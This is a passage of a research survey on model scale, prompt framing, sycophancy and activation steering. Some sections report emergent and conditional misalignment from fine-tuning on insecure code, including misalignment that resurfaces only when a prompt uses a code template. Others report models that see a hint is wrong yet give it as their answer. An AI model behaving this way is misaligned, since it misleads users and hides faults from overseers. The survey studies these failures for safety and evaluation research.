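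Choosing which layers to train was more effective. The slope β for the spread of unsafe advice from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For example, if further training raised a model's rate of unsafe answers to medical questions from 50 to 84 percent, its rate on do-it-yourself questions would rise from 16 percent to about 36 percent with a slope of 0.63, and to about 26 percent with a slope of 0.37. But sycophancy spread almost completely to other topics whichever layers they trained.

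### A means of control and a weakness

If a small amount of data changes a larger model's character more, developers could correct the model with less data, but a mistake or an attack could also do damage with less. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment rate of a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1 percent with only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Such corrections can be incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Some misalignment of this kind remained even with only 5 percent insecure code in the mixture, and also when the researchers first trained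 a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples.

Blocking the responsible features during training has a similar limitation. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking them reduced misalignment by up to 95 percent without harming the intended task, but the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough.

None of these experiments compared how much good data it takes to correct models of different sizes, so it is still unclear whether larger models are also easier to correct. A developer who fine-tunes a very large model therefore has more reason to expect unwanted changes than easy repairs. Testing the model with prompts that resemble the training data can reveal changes that standard questions miss. Monitoring persona features may give an earlier warning. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while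 the standard misalignment score was still zero.

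## Are larger models less swayed by how a request is worded?

Users can change a model's behavior without meaning to, just by wording a request differently. Larger models are less swayed than smaller ones by some kinds of wording, most clearly when a question suggests a wrong answer. The trend is uneven for simple rewording, and there is little evidence about whether size matters for emotional wording.

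A good model should treat different kinds of wording differently:

- Rewording keeps both the meaning and the emphasis, as when "How do I renew my passport?" becomes "What's the process for renewing a passport?" It should make no difference to the answer.
- Framing keeps the facts but shifts the emphasis, for example from a 60 percent chance of success to a 40 percent chance of failure. It shouldn't change a decision that depends only on the facts.
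- A stated opinion adds information, because users are sometimes right. A model can treat it as evidence, but shouldn't give up a well-supported answer just to agree.
- Emotional wording can reasonably change the tone of an answer, and sometimes the advice, but not the solution to a math problem.

### Separating framing from noise

Almost any change to a prompt will change some answers, so to show a framing effect, a change in framing has to alter more answers than simple rewording does. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Framing Matters*, using about 24,000 scenarios that included moral dilemmas, medical triage and Supreme Court cases. Each scenario had two options. A model answered every version of a scenario ten times, and its majority answer counted as its decision. The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which the decision differs from the model's decision on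 the original text.

framing effect = (flip rate after framing) − (flip rate after paraphrasing)

The researchers tried three kinds of framing to push the model away from its original choice. Value framing retells the scenario to highlight a value that favors the other option, such as safety or personal freedom. Time framing describes the immediate effects of the other option and the long-term effects of the original choice. Vivid framing turns the other option into an action scene.

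| Kind of framing | Flip rate after framing | Flip rate after paraphrasing | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 36–47% | 18–22% | 21.3 |
| Time | 23–38% | 16–23% | 8.6 |
| Vivid | 9–17% | 11–19% | about 0 |

The ranges cover the three main models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gaps are the averages Hwang and colleagues report. Vivid framing changes up to 17 percent of decisions, but no more than the ordinary rewording used as the paraphrase baseline.

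Comparing model sizes also requires a paraphrase baseline. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its decision in 86 percent of framed cases, compared with 29 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. The study gives no paraphrase baseline for the larger model, so these figures don't show that it is three times as easily swayed. More than half of the larger model's changed decisions also involved only a small shift in the probabilities of the options, which can happen when a model is close to undecided.

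### Does rewording matter less to larger models?

An early measure of prompt sensitivity comes from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*. They compared how likely a model is to give the same response after different versions of a prompt:

sensitivity = average of |ln(P(y | x′) ÷ P(y | x))| ÷ (number of tokens in y)

Here x and x′ are two versions of the prompt, y is the model's response to x, and the average is over all pairs of versions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on multiple-choice questions, the result was 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes in layout. This means a paraphrase typically changed the probability of the response by a factor of about 1.2 per token (e^0.16), and a new layout changed it by a factor of about 3 (e^1.12).

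Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters was more sensitive than one with 1 billion on multiple-choice questions and about equally sensitive on open-ended ones. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters was not always less sensitive than the 7-billion version. Adding one worked example to the prompt usually reduced sensitivity much more than using a larger model did. In the Llama 2 base model, it reduced sensitivity to paraphrases from 0.16 to 0.035.

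*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar early result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its performance varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models from six families with five prompt templates, and concluded that several factors together influence a model's sensitivity. *Promptception* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, and found that one with 1 billion parameters was highly sensitive, while models with 8 and 38 billion were about equally steady. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), the variation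 in accuracy across formats fell from 7.1 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to 2.6 in the 32-billion one, but rose from 3.9 points in a smaller Gemma 3 model to 5.9 in the 27-billion one.

### Why a small model can look steady

A model that gives random answers will show little effect of wording, because it shows little effect of anything. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, separated these cases with 24 estimation questions on topics such as travel and personal finance. They made 12 versions of each question by changing a fact that should change the answer, such as the user's income. They then paraphrased the questions by translating them through several languages and back into English, and collected 25 answers to each prompt. This let them divide the variation in the answers into three shares:

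share due to meaning + share due to wording + remaining random variation = 1

In the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, changes in meaning explained only about 20 percent of the variation, and most of the rest was random. In the three larger models (Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion), changes in meaning explained about 50 percent, but wording also explained a larger share than in the smaller models.

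Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of the variation in a small model's answers comes from the meaning of the request, 4 percent from its wording and 76 percent from chance, while for a large model the shares are 50, 15 and 35 percent. The large model is almost four times as sensitive to wording, but it is clearly better because its answers depend much more on what the user is asking. A test that measures only sensitivity to wording would rank the small model higher. The measured improvement also levels off with size. On an index that rewards sensitivity to meaning and penalizes sensitivity to wording, the 70-billion-parameter model was only modestly better than the 12-billion-parameter one.

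### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A program that accepts only the letter B, for example, will mark "the second option" wrong even when B is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They concluded that much of the sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and scoring answers by their log-likelihood, and that modern models are steadier than earlier work suggested.

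But scoring errors can't explain all of the effect of wording. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text, so a program has nothing to misread. One task was to set the priority of a support ticket according to a stated rule. Rewording the rule changed accuracy by 12 to 18 points in a family of models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and by 24 points in Jev, a commercial model that was the most accurate of these models on the task. These are specialized classifiers, so the figures may not apply to chat models.

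### Leading questions

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on framing and size. It tested nine open models from four families on questions about law, finance and medicine. Each question suggests either the correct answer or a wrong one, while the facts stay the same. For example, a user describes a small-claims case, and the question is whether this is a courts issue or, in another version, whether it is a consumer issue. Some versions also add a reason supporting the suggested answer.

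The strict score counts a case as correct only if the model answers every phrasing of it correctly. The table gives this score for questions that suggest the correct answer and for questions that suggest a wrong one. The gap between the two shows how much the suggestion affects the score.

| Model | Multiple choice, correct answer suggested | Multiple choice, wrong answer suggested | Gap, in points | Yes/no, wrong answer suggested |
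|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2% | 17.6% | 56.6 | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0% | 30.9% | 43.1 | 13.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.8% | 38.8% | 34.0 | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2% | 23.1% | 50.1 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% | 51.5% | 8.5 | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 18.6% | 58.6 | 38.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 63.8% | 47.3% | 16.5 | 15.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 63.2% | 32.7% | 30.5 | 21.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.8% | 46.6% | 15.2 | 12.0% |

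On multiple-choice questions, the larger models in all four families were less swayed by wrong suggestions. They also gained less from correct ones, which is consistent with relying less on suggestions in general. Better knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, because all nine models scored between 55 and 62 percent on neutral questions. The Gemma and Llama comparisons are the most informative because each uses models from a single release, whereas Phi-3 and Phi-4 differ in generation as well as size.

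On yes/no questions, Kim and colleagues describe a weaker version of the same trend, but scores under wrong suggestions fall with size in three of the four model families. One possible reason is that some small models tend to say yes. Mistral 7B correctly answered every question whose answer was yes in about 31 percent of cases, but there was no case where it correctly answered every question whose answer was no. A model with this habit can get a high strict score without resisting the framing at all. None of the nine models answered every yes/no version of even one case correctly.

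Suggesting a wrong answer in the question lowered accuracy more than giving a misleading reason. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 34 percent accuracy when the multiple-choice question itself suggested a wrong answer, and 77 percent when only the reason was misleading. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 61 and 67 percent, so it improved only on leading questions.

### The same odds, different advice

Large commercial models still respond to framing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 risky decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. They stated the same odds either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of not getting it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

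The recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases. Across the seven models, the rate ranged from 21.6 percent in Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent in GPT-4o mini. Of the changes, 98 percent involved "uncertain", and only 0.63 percent of all cases went directly from yes to no. Most often, a model that was uncertain about the positive version advised against the action in the negative version.

Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, the advice changed 7.1 percent of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34.3 percent of the time when the framing changed. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the framing figure to 6.7 percent, about the level of random variation.

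The study can't show an effect of size, because the developers of six of the seven models don't publish parameter counts. Capability alone doesn't seem to prevent wording from swaying a model, since GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4 percent of cases and the less capable GPT-4.1 mini did so in 29.2 percent.

### When the user states an opinion

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. But many current studies find less sycophancy in larger models. The results may differ partly because the current studies measure whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A model with more knowledge has more reason to resist the suggestion.

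*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that user opinions influenced every model tested, but that larger models kept their correct answers more reliably. They were not consistently better at correcting their own mistakes without help. They also tended to become more confident after a user gave an opinion, even when they switched to a wrong answer.

On medical questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models were clearly less sycophantic, across sizes from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The trend was weaker in Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The study adjusts its sycophancy scores for erratic changes of answer, much as the paraphrase baseline does for framing. This lowered the scores most noticeably for models under 8 billion parameters, so raw sycophancy rates probably exaggerate the decline with size.

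Other results don't fit a steady decline:

- *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that several medium-sized models were especially weak when the user appealed to authority.
- *SyPS* (2026) found the lowest sensitivity to social cues in its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, but wide differences among models with 7 to 14 billion.
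- Two studies of models that process images disagree. Sycophancy fell steeply with size among the small models in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), but rose with size in most of the models in *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025), even as deference to authority fell.

On hard problems, a weak model may resist a wrong hint only because it can't use it. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-3.5 never adopted the wrong hint on hard math problems, while stronger models sometimes did. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong hint 24 to 32 percent of the time. In the failures that the researchers examined, the stronger model worked out the correct answer and noted that the hint was wrong but still gave the hint as its answer, so more knowledge would not fix this kind of failure.

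The measured rate also depends on how the user's opinion is worded. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) put questions in six African languages to seven models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, then named a wrong answer. When they called that answer correct instead of possible, the models chose it 30.4 percentage points more often on average, though the increase ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across three sets of wording. In one test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the wrong answer from 70.8 to 4.2 percent, a larger change than all but a few differences between model sizes.

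### Two kinds of sycophancy, from different stages of training

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tracked sycophancy across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two distinct behaviors. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources in the same order as its post-trained versions. Base models rarely abandoned an answer they had already given when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did. If the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Comparing model sizes could therefore give different results for the two behaviors, and the second behavior will depend on how developers trained each model.

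Post-training may also account for a large difference at a fixed size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) scored five Qwen models on resistance to sycophancy. In the two generations with more than one model, the larger model scored higher. In Qwen3.5, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 and the 2-billion-parameter model 2.6. In Qwen2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.3 and the 7-billion-parameter model 13.7. But the 4-billion-parameter model from Qwen3 scored 13.1, about twice as high as the Qwen3.5 model of the same size.

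### Emotional wording

EmotionPrompt, a 2023 study of six models and 45 tasks, reported that adding emotionally charged sentences to prompts could substantially change performance. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result and a later extension to negative emotions, and notes recent work finding that the effect depends on the input. Adding an emotional sentence is therefore not a reliable way to improve answers.

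Tests of emotional wording have to change the emotion without changing the task. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4o to write a short emotional sentence to go before each question, with instructions not to change the facts, numbers or difficulty. Otherwise, an urgent message might change the answer by making the situation sound more serious.

Emotional wording still has some effects in recent tests. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel and Liang, 2026) compared prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity at different intensities. Positive wording led to more accurate and less toxic answers, but also to more sycophantic ones. None of these findings establishes whether larger models respond more or less to emotional wording.

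### Does the wording change an internal state?

Most of this evidence covers only behavior, since Kim, Zhang, and Kunievsky and Evans all measured models' answers, not their activations. Research on emotion offers a partial link to internal states, because the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to a prompt's content, but those experiments didn't compare different wordings of the same facts.

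Hwang and colleagues connected framing to internal activity in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to compare cases where framing changed the decision with cases where it didn't. The activations looked almost the same in the early and middle layers, then diverged sharply in the last few. With time framing, they moved toward words such as "immediate" and "instantly". Value framing, which changed the most decisions, produced no such readable pattern.

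They also tested whether these changes affect decisions. They found the four directions along which time and vivid framing moved the activations most, then removed those directions while the model read the prompt. Their full method also used a system prompt and a steering vector to point the model toward its own stated values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full method reduced the flip rate under time framing from 30.2 to 13.3 percent. With only the system prompt and steering vector, the rate rose to 45.6 percent. The removed directions therefore seem to account for much of the effect of time framing, at least when the other two parts are in use.

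*Perturbation Probing* is the only one of these studies that compares an internal measure across model sizes, and its result is unclear. It estimates the ratio of the sycophancy signal from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, to the signal from the direct path through the residual stream. The study attributes differences in this ratio mainly to the post-training method, and the two Qwen3.5 models do have similar ratios (0.34 and 0.32). But the two Qwen2.5 models, which share a post-training generation, have the highest and lowest ratios, at 1.06 and 0.23.

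No comparable measurement exists for framing. A leading question might move a larger model's activations less, or move them just as much but have less effect on the answer.

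## Is editing activations a more usable control than a written instruction?

Developers usually control a model through its prompt. A developer who wants formal answers can ask for them there or add a steering vector for formality to the model's activations. Either method is usable only if it produces the intended change without making the answer worse or changing other behavior. Written instructions do better by that standard in most published comparisons. But developers can adjust the strength of an edit in small steps, and users may find edits harder to undo with a clever prompt.

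### Effects and side effects of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 19 ways of steering activations, two kinds of written instruction and two kinds of fine-tuning, all tested on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. Most methods were tested on 500 concepts.

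The researchers also tracked 11 possible side effects. These covered fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, following formatting rules, two kinds of social bias, successful jailbreaks and needless refusals. They combined them into one figure:

side effects = average of (score without steering − score with steering) ÷ (range of the scale)

The sign was reversed for measures where lower is better. A result of 0.10 means the model got worse by a tenth of the scale on average.

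No activation method made the models express the concepts more strongly than a tailored written instruction did without causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. In a separate test on 50 concepts, A-PSR had more effect than the instruction, at 1.31 and 1.41 points compared with 0.96 and 1.08. But it also reduced the relevance of the answers more, by 0.48 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 0.20 in the larger one, compared with 0.11 and 0.04 for the instruction.

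Written instructions can also have strong effects. A blunter instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51.

The overall result doesn't depend much on weighting all 11 side effects equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8 percent of them no method beat the tailored instruction on both effect and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 percent in the smaller model and 92 percent in the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find an edit that does better.

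Settings that look safe during tuning can also fail later. Raj retested his chosen settings on new questions. Under the 1-point limit on lost accuracy, only 37.5 percent still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7 percent under the 3-point limit and 76.8 percent under the 5-point limit. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the limits did not cover.

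### Why instructions allow finer control

An instruction enters at the start of the text, but attention carries its influence to later tokens, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes. That influence can therefore vary from token to token, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that instructions change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained small models to imitate this by estimating from each activation how strongly to steer. A-PSR applies their method at every layer.

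This difference may explain where steering vectors fail. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests control at three levels of detail. For example, the coarse goal might be to express autonomy, the middle one to express it through self-directed choices, and the fine one to include the word "self-authored". The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style. The score runs from 0 to 4 and combines how well the response expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the request and how fluent it is.

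| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Vector from averaged differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At the coarse level, the vectors match the instruction but have different weaknesses. For personality traits, the instruction expressed the trait too weakly, scoring 2.57 against 3.16 for the averaged-differences vector, while the vector pulled answers off topic, scoring 3.28 for relevance against 3.83 for the instruction.

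At the fine level, the averaged-differences vector had almost no effect. Increasing its strength did not help, and the search for the best strength usually selected the lowest value. Constant steering suits a quality of the whole text, such as enthusiasm, better than a word that needs to appear only once. Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but the evaluation doesn't compare sizes within a family.

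### Steering one behavior changes others

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped how steering one of 67 behaviors, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, affects the others. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. They built a vector for each behavior from averaged differences in activations and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they were built for.

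The researchers applied each vector to up to 96 prompts at five strengths, all within the range where the text remained intact. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors. For each pair of behaviors A and B, they fitted a line relating B's score to how strongly they steered A. The average slope is one entry in a matrix of effects.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix.

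Steering one behavior changed about 22 others in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 32 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 33 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is weak evidence that side effects grow with size, because the Qwen model had about as many as the larger Gemma model. Measurements were also less repeatable in the smallest model (0.83, versus 0.89 and 0.91 in the others), so small effects there were harder to detect.

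The side effects of steering can depend on which of two behaviors is steered. Among pairs where steering each behavior significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

This undermines a common safety check, which uses the angle between two vectors to predict whether steering with one will affect the behavior the other controls. The angle is the same in both directions, so it can't predict cases where the two vectors have opposite effects on each other's behavior. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A vector that points well away from the refusal direction can still change how often the model refuses.

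Ong and colleagues forecast side effects without steering the model at all. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, they learned a map W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the edited layer. They also trained a probe r for each behavior at the later layer. The forecast is

effect of steering A on B = (W × vector for A) · (probe for B)

W estimates the added vector's form at the later layer, and the dot product estimates whether the vector will raise or lower B. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecasts were correct about the direction 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts ranked the side effects of new vectors about equally well in the two Gemma models, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.39.

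The method is weaker at finding the largest effects. A simple average of how much each behavior had changed under other vectors did better, but computing that average requires steering the model first. The forecast is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the tests.

### Several vectors at once

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Used one at a time, the vectors worked best for overall qualities such as a formal tone. The vector for rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the worst. Many vectors also had less effect in summaries and emails than in the short answers used to tune them.

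Adding a second vector lowered the average expression of the two traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100. Removing the overlap between the vectors did not prevent this drop. In Qwen, expression still fell by 28.5 points, and coherence averaged 36.8 out of 100. Giving the vectors equal length and adding their average at layer 20 worked better. Expression fell by 20.1 points, and coherence was 75.9.

With four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the traits or moved the text away from them. Coherence generally fell too, but it rose when the researchers averaged vectors of equal length:

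added vector = α × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4

Each trait then gets only a quarter of the strength α, so the text may stay coherent partly because the steering is weaker. Raising α could restore some of the effect, but developers might have to retune it whenever the number of traits changes.

The study doesn't compare editing activations with written instructions, so it doesn't show that asking for four traits in the prompt would work better. Its two models are also nearly the same size, and the researchers caution that the limits may not apply to much larger models.

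### Does the gap widen with size?

Yang and colleagues based their test on the one introduced in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used the same two Gemma 2 models. The table compares the two studies at layer 20. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines concept expression, relevance and fluency. The figures from Yang and colleagues are gains over the unsteered model in the 50-concept test.

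| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | Yang and colleagues, 2B | Yang and colleagues, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Averaged differences | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| RePS (trained vector) | – | – | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| A-PSR (push varies by token) | – | – | 0.95 | 1.18 |

In AxBench, the instruction's lead over the best vector method grew from 0.22 points in the smaller model to 0.45 in the larger one. This was because the larger model followed the instruction much better, not because the vector got worse. In the later study, the instruction's lead over the same method grew only from 0.40 to 0.45, and its lead over RePS shrank from 0.21 to 0.15. A-PSR scored higher than the instruction at both sizes on this measure, which leaves out most side effects.

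Single-layer edits may appear to improve with model size because the larger model was edited at a better depth. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. About three-quarters of the way through the larger model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.40 in AxBench, lower than in the smaller model.

A-PSR avoids this problem because it edits every layer, but its lead depends on the amount of training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it scored 0.16 points below the instruction in the smaller model and 0.15 points below it in the larger one.

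*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 27 billion parameters and introduced RePS, which trains a vector to make answers that contain a concept more likely than answers that don't. To suppress a concept, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along the vector. RePS narrowed the gap between steering and written instructions in Gemma models of four sizes. For suppression, it beat an older training method only in the two larger models. But those models belong to a later generation, Gemma 3, and the researchers tested them on fewer concepts.

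Better methods could also change the gap without a change in model size. In AxBench, steering with sparse autoencoder latents averaged 0.17, compared with 0.62 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to the LoRA result by choosing and labeling the latents more carefully.

No study has tested whether the gap between instructing a model and editing its activations widens across comparable models, from small ones to the size that companies deploy. Most research on editing activations uses models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, according to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025).

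### Why developers and auditors need the answer

If instructions become more effective relative to edits as models grow, developers can rely on prompts for everyday control and save edits for cases where a prompt is too easy to override. Suppression is one such case, since jailbreaks that defeated written instructions often failed against the edits in tests of RePS. Activation capping is another edit that could limit unwanted behavior without depending on the prompt. If edits improve as much as instructions do, developers would have more reason to do the extra tuning and testing that edits require.

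Outside auditors can often prompt a commercial model but have no access to its activations. If instructions can bring out nearly everything that activation edits can, prompting may be enough to explore the model's behavior. If not, auditors need access to the activations to find traits that the model doesn't show when instructed to, such as the "evil" trait in gpt-oss-20b.

The benchmarks can't show whether auditors would find editing activations more usable than a written instruction, because they mostly test harmless concepts that a model is unlikely to refuse. Auditors also need to know whether a developer edits the deployed model's activations, because an edit doesn't appear in the prompt and tests of the unedited model would miss its side effects.

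## Which measurements would settle the question?

Most comparisons of steering across model sizes include two to five models, which makes it hard to tell a trend from chance. A decisive study would need more models, as well as controls for several errors that can look like an effect of size or hide one. No open model family yet has everything such a study requires, but several have part of it.

### How many models does a trend need?

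The usual test of a correlation r across n models calculates

t = |r| × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

If there is no real relationship and the data are normally distributed, t follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, according to teaching material from the University of Sheffield. A correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. The thresholds in the table come from UConn's *r Critical Value Table*. Squaring a threshold gives the share of the variation between models that model size must account for if the correlation is to be significant.

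| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation | Share of differences that size must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.950 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.878 | 77% |
| 7 | 0.754 | 57% |
| 13 | 0.553 | 31% |

The test needs more than two models, because a straight line passes through any two points. The negative correlations that Deshpande and colleagues report for two OLMo-2 models therefore don't establish a trend.

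The three Llama 2 models tested by Ali and colleagues don't establish a trend with scale. Their fitted peak effects have a correlation of about −0.76 with the logarithm of model size, and a trend across three models would require −0.997. Across the five Pythia models in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the correlation with log size is 0.99 for readability, which is strong enough to establish a trend, and 0.62 for the steering effect, which isn't. These data therefore support a rise in readability with scale but leave open whether the steering effect changes.

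Researchers should repeat the analysis with each size left out in turn, because a few models can produce the whole correlation even when it passes the threshold. This happened in Schreiber and Goldstein's 13-model study of emergent misalignment. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) calls five models a safe bet for predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones, but shows that one unusual model can spoil the fit.

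More training runs help, but testing more concepts doesn't solve the problem, because 500 concepts in three models still cover only three sizes. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, making ten at each of five sizes, all with different random seeds. With 50 models, a correlation of about 0.28 would be significant.

It is also hard to show that there is no trend. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward 24 concepts, such as Paris. In raw units, the effect grew steadily with size. They then set strength as a share of activation length and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Measured as the change in the target's log-probability relative to a control, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). Across the whole range of sizes, that interval corresponds to anything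 from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. A rise of 3.3 would be substantial, since the effect in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 4.9.

### Would a different vector have worked as well?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a problem in a Qwen model that random vectors of equal length, like those in the pretraining experiments on OLMo-3, can miss.

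Researchers gave the model ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what to do. They then added a vector that represents the task. A score of 1 means the vector helped the correct answer as much as copying in activations at every later layer from a prompt with unshuffled answers.

In Llama, the vector for translating English to Spanish scored 0.82, while four comparison directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs to the past tense scored 0.54, but three other structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67, and one of them was the vector for a different task. A random direction scored only 0.18 in Qwen, and that comparison alone would normally suggest that the past-tense vector is specific to its task.

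The edits were 77 times as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At the natural size, both vectors scored below 0.02. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, so they can't tell whether Qwen models are generally less selective.

If larger models respond more to structured edits of every kind, every steering vector will seem stronger in them. A study of scale should therefore subtract the average effect of equally long vectors for other concepts. Raj adds a comparison direction that changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real vector does, because edits of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts.

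### Potency and range from the same curve

Comparing steering effects at only one strength can hide opposite changes. Pinto tested steering in chat and in agents over a range of strengths. As an agent, a Llama model needed about 21 percent more strength than in chat to reach half of the full effect, while a Qwen model needed about 37 percent less. At one chosen strength, however, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was 1.00 for the Llama model and 1.04 for the Qwen model, which suggests almost no change in either.

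The same method would work for comparing a small model with a large one:

change in potency = ln(half-effect strength in the small model) − ln(half-effect strength in the large model)

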